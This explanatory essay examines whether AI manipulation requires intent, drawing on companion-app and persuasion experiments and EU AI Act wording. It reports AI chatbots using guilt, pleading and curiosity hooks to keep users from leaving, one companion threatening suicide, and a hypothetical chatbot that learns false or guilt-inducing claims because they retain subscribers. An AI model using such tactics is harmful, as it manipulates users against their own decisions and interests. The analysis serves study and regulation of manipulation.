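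The study also did not test whether Gemini used the tactics "deliberately", as its definition requires. The rise from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent shows that Gemini used more of them when told to, but the deliberate choice was the researchers'. The 8.8 per cent is more interesting because nobody had asked for those cues. Gemini might have used them to pursue the hidden goal, or just out of habits of speech picked up in training. A test for functional intent, in which some participants agreed with the model early on, could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

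### Companion apps when users say goodbye

Experiments on AI companions come closer to measuring the effect itself, because participants reported what they felt. De Freitas and colleagues began with the audit in which five companion apps answered 37 per cent of goodbyes with an emotional tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, used none in 200 goodbyes, which shows that companion apps do not have to use guilt or pleading. Including Flourish lowers the overall share to 31 per cent.

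In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

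| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to give up the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 | 70 |

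All five tactics kept people longer, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why, even after the plea. After the hint, people seemed to stay out of curiosity, judging by the questionnaires. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every tactic, for instance to tell the chatbot off, but not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that a single short conversation would create enough closeness for guilt, which may matter more to people with a longer attachment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study's diaries and interviews cover too few people to show how often guilt keeps users from leaving, and the absence of a guilt effect in 15-minute chats with an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't show that this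 is rare.

People can also stay longer without changing their minds. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back after a chatbot used one of the tactics. In three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent of the people replied politely. Being polite to a program may be a mistake, but someone who says goodbye twice and then leaves has still acted on her original decision. The extra seconds are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot's reply damaged her reasoning.

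Everyone in the sample who wrote back to the hint expressed curiosity, but it is hard to say whether that was a mistake, because it depends on what the chatbot says next. A user's curiosity is appropriate if the chatbot goes on to mention that she left a question unanswered an hour ago, but the hint misled her if the chatbot has nothing to add. The same hint can therefore pass or fail a test like Barnhill's, and a study that records only how long people stay doesn't distinguish these cases.

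### Whether people notice, and whether they lose by it

Some accounts add that the target must be unaware of the influence or must be harmed by it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll and co-authors, treats covertness and harm as two of the dimensions along which notions of manipulation differ. An influence is covert, roughly, to the extent that the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to change her. Tarsney attributes to the paper a definition that includes covertness, and objects that advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what they are looking at. The companion experiments support him, at least as evidence of how people use the word. Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, which they could hardly have done if manipulation had to escape notice.

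Covertness may still make manipulation more effective. The hint kept people longest and didn't make them any keener to give up the app. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting it. Those ratings suggest that people do notice it to some extent, but they seem to mind it less than being grabbed or begged. De Freitas's summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they perceive an intent to manipulate. Intent can therefore matter even when influence is judged only by its effects, because those effects depend partly on what the target believes about the intent.

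A definition of manipulation that requires harm would leave out many ordinary cases. Spending eighty extra seconds in a chat window harms almost nobody, and someone manipulated into seeing a dentist by a friend is better off. Counting damage to a person's reasoning as a harm in itself, as Akbulut and colleagues do, avoids this problem. But it also makes every manipulation harmful by definition, so the requirement no longer excludes anything. Barnhill's condition lies between the two, since she requires only that this way of falling short typically or probably goes against the person's interests.

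### Which sixty subscribers, and why they stayed

The difference in wording between the cancellation chatbot's two replies accounts for the 60 extra subscribers in every 1,000. But nobody received both replies, so the comparison doesn't identify the people whose decisions changed, which makes it weaker evidence about reasoning than it first appears.

It doesn't even show that the plea kept only 60 people. Some customers who would have stayed after the plain reply may leave because the plea annoys them. If the plea drives away *c* people in 1,000, it must keep 60 + *c* who would otherwise have left. Since only 100 stay after the plain reply, *c* is at most 100, so the plea could keep anywhere from 60 to 160 people.

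The comparison also doesn't show that guilt kept subscribers paying. The plea may have reminded some of them how much they enjoyed talking to the chatbot, which is a good reason to keep paying for it.

To apply his definitions, Tarsney proposes comparing what people choose without the AI's message, what they choose after it, and what they endorse under the best approximation to semi-ideal conditions that researchers can arrange. He thinks this is unrealistic at scale, because testing a single model across many topics would take thousands of hours of human work. He would rather train separate AI systems to flag misleading statements. But a firm could do it for one chatbot and one decision. A week after the conversation, it could send both groups the relevant facts: the price, how often they had used the service, what they would lose by leaving, and that the chatbot has no feelings to hurt.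 It could then give them a few days to reverse their decision at no cost.

| Decision after the reply, and view a week later | Plain reply | Hurt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and still wants to | 85 | 90 |
| Stayed, but would rather have left | 15 | 70 |
| Left, but would rather have stayed | 20 | 15 |
| Left, and still wants to | 880 | 825 |

With these invented numbers, 35 in 1,000 people who got the plain reply made a choice they later rejected, compared with 85 in 1,000 who got the hurt one. The hurt reply helped a few people to a decision they were happy with but led many more away from one, so it is manipulative by Tarsney's test. The table also provides a check on the method, since 105 people in each group want the subscription a week later. If the hurt reply were still affecting people's judgement, perhaps by leaving them fonder of the chatbot, that number would probably be higher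 in the group that received it, and the later view would be a poor standard for judging the earlier choice.

The table still wouldn't show whether the plea gave the 70 a false belief or a misplaced feeling. To find out, the firm could send another 1,000 users the hurt reply with a clear statement that the chatbot can't be hurt. If only 110 of them stayed, most of the effect depended on a false belief, but if 155 stayed, most of it persisted even when users were told the truth. The second result wouldn't be very surprising. Michal Luria, who studies these relationships at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. In that case, the plea would pass a test for false beliefs alone. It could still be manipulative under Barnhill's definition, because guilt towards something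 that cannot be hurt is misplaced even in a person who knows the facts.

### Honest error

Suppose the chatbot tells a subscriber that she will lose her saved playlists if she leaves. This was true until the firm changed its policy last week, but the chatbot is still relying on the old help page. Because she believes this false claim, she keeps paying for something she doesn't want and would otherwise have left. A chatbot that made up the claim to keep her would have had the same effect. Yet we don't say that a friend who misremembers the time of a train has manipulated the person who misses it.

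Wood's definition might exclude the playlists, because nothing interferes with how she reasons from what she believes. The same reasoning would exclude many lies. Barnhill's ideals include having true beliefs, and the reply works through a mistake, so her definition and the intention-free reading of Noggle's both seem to cover the case. Tarsney's definition certainly covers it. He leaves out intentions partly because a language model can invent a slanderous story about a real person when nobody meant to deceive. But he later treats such inventions as a capability problem, which should become less common as models improve, and deception as an alignment problem, which may get worse. Under his definition, an invented story that people believe is deceptive, so he needs something besides the effect to distinguish such inventions from deception.

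One could consistently accept the result and count honest errors as manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the source of the DeepMind study's list of cues, describes deception as successfully claiming that false things are true. This covers the playlists too, though the paper presents it as a simplification. A regulator who only wants customers to stop losing money could use such a broad notion. But it puts a chatbot that pressures people in the same category as an out-of-date timetable, and most people who complain of manipulation think they are complaining about something other than honest errors.

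The alternative is to add a condition. *AI Deception* (2023) doesn't require a system to have the goal of producing false beliefs, but it does require those beliefs to be systematically related to some outcome in the system's training or functioning. Without that relation, an old help page would count as deceptive, because it gives everyone who consults it the same wrong answer. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) quotes Leonard Dung's definition of a capacity for deception, which requires that the behaviour occur "because" the false beliefs serve the system's goals. This brings back the explanatory condition, so applying the definition again requires knowing more than the effect.

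Berger thinks Tarsney's and Dung's definitions are both too broad, since they group simple and fairly harmless cases with the strategic deception that worries researchers most. On Berger's definition, a system strategically deceives someone only if it represents the claim as false, wants the person to believe it, and acts as it does for that reason. Here "represents" and "wants" refer to states that guide behaviour, which even a thermostat has in a very limited form. The playlists are then an honest error, because the chatbot has no representation of the new policy. But the hurt reply may not count as strategic deception either, if the chatbot represents nothing about whether it can be hurt. That is acceptable in a definition of strategic deception, but a definition of manipulation with the same conditions would exclude much of what the subscribers object to.

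Investigators relying on effects alone could look at the direction of a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose it gives 40 wrong answers about what happens when people cancel, and 36 of them make leaving look worse than it is. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 36 favouring staying would be about one in ten million. But errors are seldom independent. If 33 of the 36 came from the old help page, the pattern disappears, because the other seven errors split three in favour of staying and four in favour of leaving.

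The woman with the playlists may not care which kind of mistake it was, since she wants the same correction and refund either way. The difference also won't matter under a rule that covers a practice for its "objective or effect", if the effect alone is enough. But the firm has to know which kind it was to fix it. Updating the page will fix an honest error. If the chatbot made the claim because the claim keeps people from leaving, and its training continues to reward that, it may soon tell them something else that isn't true.

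## How laws and evaluation rules word the intent requirement

Legislators who want to ban manipulation have to decide whether a regulator must prove intent. If the ban requires intent, a firm can easily escape it by letting software choose its tactics and never looking at them. Without that requirement, the ban may cover honest mistakes and ordinary advertising. In Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, some of the wording suggests that intent is required and some suggests that it is not.

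Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system in the EU if it influences people through subliminal techniques, which they don't consciously notice, or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" behaviour. Distorting behaviour here means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone has to intend the manipulation, but "or the effect" suggests that intent isn't required.

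### How the wording changed

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the ban in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each adopted their own version before the final text became law in 2024.

| Version | Techniques | Purpose or effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Subliminal | "in order to" distort behaviour | Physical or psychological |
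| Council, 2022 | Subliminal | "with the objective to or the effect of" distorting it | Physical or psychological |
| Parliament, 2023 | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | "with the objective to or the effect of" distorting it | Significant |
| Final text, 2024 | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | "with the objective, or the effect of" distorting it | Significant |

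The 2021 wording would probably not have covered the cancellation chatbot. "In order to" requires a purpose, a plea that the subscriber can read isn't subliminal, and losing money is neither a physical nor a psychological harm. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, noted that the Commission thought other regulation might cover further kinds of manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the later changes as broadening the ban, partly because a mere effect on behaviour became enough. Parliament's version already contained both "purposefully" and "effect", so the tension between them did not come from merging two drafts.

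Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, objected that Parliament's version left its main terms undefined. They proposed identifying purposefully manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, following *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and they used "intent" in that paper's functional sense. This would give "purposefully" a fairly clear meaning without requiring proof of what a developer intended. But a chatbot that merely repeats a learned pattern of pleading would escape the ban, and regulators would depend on experiments that are still hard to interpret.

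Covertness causes a different problem, because Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that guilt trips needn't be covert but still look for highly covert actions in their final test. That test would probably exclude the hurt reply. Their definition of an informed decision is also partly circular, because one of its four parts is the absence of manipulation, which is what a regulator would be trying to determine.

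They had a better point about preferences. Parliament's draft protected people's behaviour, but a system can change what someone likes now and benefit from it much later. For example, a chatbot could make a subscriber fond of it over the spring, and she then wouldn't ask to cancel in the autumn. The final text still mentions only behaviour and decisions.

### What the guidelines do with "purposefully"

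The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it reads the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed or "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. On this reading, the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so".

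According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because they earn high scores when people rate its replies. The hurt reply became common in much the same way as in the second case, except that its score depended on whether customers stayed rather than on ratings. The guidelines exempt "merely incidental" behaviour, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

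They don't explain what it means for a technique to aim at something objectively. It could mean that the system has functional intent, or that the technique occurs because it influences people, which is the explanatory condition that Jessica Pepp and her co-authors proposed. The explanatory reading accounts well for the exception, since an incidental effect is one that doesn't explain the behaviour. It also fits systems that learn from feedback, but it fits less well with systems that learn manipulation from their training data. If a system copies a plea from novels, the plea's effect on the subscribers who now receive it doesn't explain why the system produces it. If the ban covers that plea too, "objectively aim" may mean little more than "regularly tend".

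The condition about precautions has the same weakness as defining manipulation by the designer's care, because whether a reply counts as manipulation would depend on what the firm did to prevent it. The condition works better as a rule about liability, since it gives firms a reason to check what their systems do.

### Whether "purposefully" and "effect" can both count

The article could require an intention to use the technique, to distort behaviour or to cause harm. Under Recital 29, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, providers and deployers need not intend significant harm. The words "or the effect" mean that they need not intend the distortion either. The only remaining intent requirement is "purposefully", which applies to the use of the technique.

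On a strict reading, somebody must deliberately use manipulation, though the damage to the target's judgement may be a side effect. This reading covers a salesman who frightens his customers on purpose but doesn't care whether he impairs their judgement. It is close to Marcia Baron's combination of intent and recklessness, and it leaves neither "purposefully" nor "effect" redundant. The cancellation chatbot would fall outside the ban for the first two months, because nobody at the firm knew about the guilt trip. It could fall within the ban from the third month if the developers kept the reply to retain subscribers.

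Under the guidelines' interpretation, the purpose can belong to the technique or the system, so the chatbot could be covered from the start. The Act gives this some support by defining an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission infers that a system may itself pursue the objective of distorting behaviour, even if nobody programmed it to. This doesn't settle whether a system can intend anything, because an objective in this sense may be no more than the score that shaped its training.

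Defenders of the strict reading can point out that the guidelines themselves call for interpreting the prohibitions narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines. They can also cite Recital 29, under which it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the firm can't control. This wording would be strange if intention didn't matter. But the strict reading would let a firm avoid the ban by not finding out what its chatbot does. The ban also applies to mere effects, which seems meant to prevent that. Both readings are possible, though the guidelines' reading serves the law's purpose better.

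### False answers produced by error

The guidelines apply "purposefully" only to manipulative techniques. A technique is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information "with the objective or the effect of deceiving individuals" and influences them in a way that undermines their autonomy. Read literally, this definition might cover the chatbot that relies on an old help page and wrongly tells a subscriber that she will lose her playlists.

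The European Commission tries to avoid this result. Under its guidelines, a system that "incidentally presents false or misleading information and hallucinates" may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts such as health or elections. A warning to users is only one of the relevant facts, although the Future of Privacy Forum summarises the exemption as if it were enough.

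The guidelines define a hallucination as fabricated or incorrect information that the developers didn't intend. This definition can't distinguish an ordinary error from a false claim that a chatbot learned because it keeps people subscribed, since the developers may have intended neither. But another passage covers systems that learn deceptive techniques "simply because this increases their performance" at their task. The firm has a good case for the exemption if the claim about the playlists came from the old page, but a poor one if the chatbot learned it from the retention score. So the Commission relies mainly on why the behaviour occurs for false answers too.

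### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The ban has applied since February 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Firms that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* reviewed the list of banned practices. Most member states at its consultation saw no need to change the list, mainly because there was so little experience with it. The Commission thought the ban already covered the most harmful AI-driven uses of addictive design and dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. It planned to keep watching AI companions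 and chatbots that offer mental support.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended Article 5 in July but left the ban on manipulation as it was. It added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. These have applied since 2 December, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. They treat intent much more clearly than Article 5(1)(a) does:

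- A provider breaks the rule if producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- A provider also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.
- A deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of producing such material, so accidental output doesn't count.

If the ban on manipulation were worded the same way, the firm behind the cancellation chatbot would probably meet the second condition from the start, because earlier research had made guilt trips foreseeable, training had made them frequent, and the firm had no safeguard against them. A firm that only deployed another company's chatbot would be liable once it used the chatbot in order to manipulate people. Deciding to keep the hurt reply because it retains subscribers might well qualify as such use.

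The first enforcement steps have concerned other matters and give little indication of how authorities will read "purposefully". Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. In October, Euronews described incidents at AI laboratories as the rules' first test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

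### Purpose and effect in other rules

Other rules handle the same problem differently. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, and the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. California's privacy law defines dark patterns to determine when a consumer's consent is valid. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers of the most capable models can assess serious risks, including harmful manipulation.

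| Text | Words on purpose | Words on effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "purposefully manipulative"; "with the objective" | "or the effect" |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general test | None | "materially distorts or is likely to materially distort" |
| Digital Services Act, recital on dark patterns | "either on purpose" | "or in effect" |
| California privacy law | "designed or manipulated" | "with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" |
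| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "strategic distortion" | None |

The AI Act took its language about impairing an informed decision from the consumer directive, which doesn't require a trader to intend harm. In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC had given a customer the wrong date when he wanted to end his subscription, so he paid for longer than he needed to. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one customer and was unintentional. The directive also bans telling consumers that a trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy, with no exception for traders who say it sincerely.

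California's privacy regulations are closer to a compromise, treating a business's intent as a factor in whether something is a dark pattern but not the deciding one. A business that learns its interface impairs people's choices and doesn't fix it may be using a dark pattern, and deliberate ignorance also counts against it. The rules concern privacy choices, so they wouldn't normally cover a plea to keep a subscription. But the same approach would suit the cancellation chatbot well, because it makes the developers' decision in the third month relevant without excusing the first two months.

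The code of practice covers distortion that a model could *enable*, although its word "strategic" sounds like an intent requirement. A provider can therefore measure how well a model manipulates people when told to, without deciding whether the strategy is the model's or a user's. Google DeepMind's experiments had a similar gap between definition and measurement. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment written for governments, doesn't resolve the question of intent either.

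On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the consumer directive with a regulation that keeps the directive's substance and adds nearly twenty obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). One of these would be a ban on dark patterns, including false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) find many valuable ideas in the proposal but think parts of it need clarifying. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

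### The cancellation chatbot under Article 5(1)(a)

If the firm trains the chatbot itself and uses it with customers in the EU, it is both provider and deployer. It has also put an AI system into service, so it meets the article's opening condition.

The next condition is that the technique be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The hurt reply isn't subliminal, but under the guidelines it is probably purposefully manipulative, because the chatbot learned it from a score that rewarded keeping people. The reply is too frequent and too well rewarded to be incidental, and the firm took no precautions. It may also be deceptive, since it leads the subscriber to believe that the chatbot can be hurt. In that case, a regulator would not need to argue that the manipulation was purposeful. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, but the European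 Commission accepts that a deceptive technique can still work on people who have been told.

Distortion is harder to prove. The regulator doesn't need to show that the firm wanted to impair anyone's judgement, but the impairment has to be substantial, and authorities normally consider the likely effect on an average person in the group. The firm would point out that 840 in 1,000 people read the plea and left anyway. That wouldn't settle the question, because the guidelines' concept of the average person comes from consumer law, where the test isn't statistical and an average consumer can have cognitive biases. A follow-up survey would help the regulator if it showed, as in the earlier invented figures, that 70 of the 160 who stayed would rather have left.

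The firm's best defence is the lack of significant harm. Suppose the subscription costs €12 a month and the plea keeps people for three extra months. Each person loses €36, which few regulators would call significant. If 100,000 people a year ask to cancel, the plea keeps 6,000 more of them than the plain reply would, and together they pay €216,000. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", so adding up small losses probably isn't enough.

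Some subscribers might lose much more by keeping an expensive subscription for years, and Recital 29 includes harms that build up over time. If the service were an AI companion and the plea deepened an unhealthy dependence, the harm could be psychological. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, might apply if the chatbot singled out people who had just lost their jobs. But that ban also requires significant harm, and the guidelines' worst examples involve such harm too, such as a companion app that contributes to suicidal behaviour.

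For most subscribers, then, the hurt reply could meet every other condition and still fall outside the ban. Consumer law has no such threshold. Under the directive, deciding whether to keep a subscription counts as a transactional decision. A regulator would therefore have to show that the reply was likely to change that decision for an average consumer and that using it fell short of professional diligence, but not that anyone lost a large sum.

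### Why the law need not settle the philosophical question

The AI Act doesn't ban every manipulative system. The European Commission's guidelines have a separate heading for manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. One example is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

Legal definitions also serve purposes that philosophical accounts don't. Legislators have to consider what a regulator can prove, how firms will respond and how large the fines are. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, but botanists could still classify them as fruit. Similarly, when the Council replaced "in order to" with "the objective to or the effect of" in 2022, it changed what a regulator would have to prove, but that doesn't seem to make the same guilt trip more manipulative.

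The phrase "purposefully manipulative" is weak evidence about whether the ordinary concept of manipulation requires intent. The drafters may have thought that techniques can be manipulative without a purpose, since "purposefully" would otherwise be redundant. But legal drafters often add redundant words for emphasis or to be safe, as in "null and void", so they may equally have been making an intent requirement explicit.

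A philosopher who thinks that manipulation requires intent can still support a law based on effects. Similarly, many people think that only a deliberate falsehood is a lie, but they also want traders to compensate customers for careless falsehoods.
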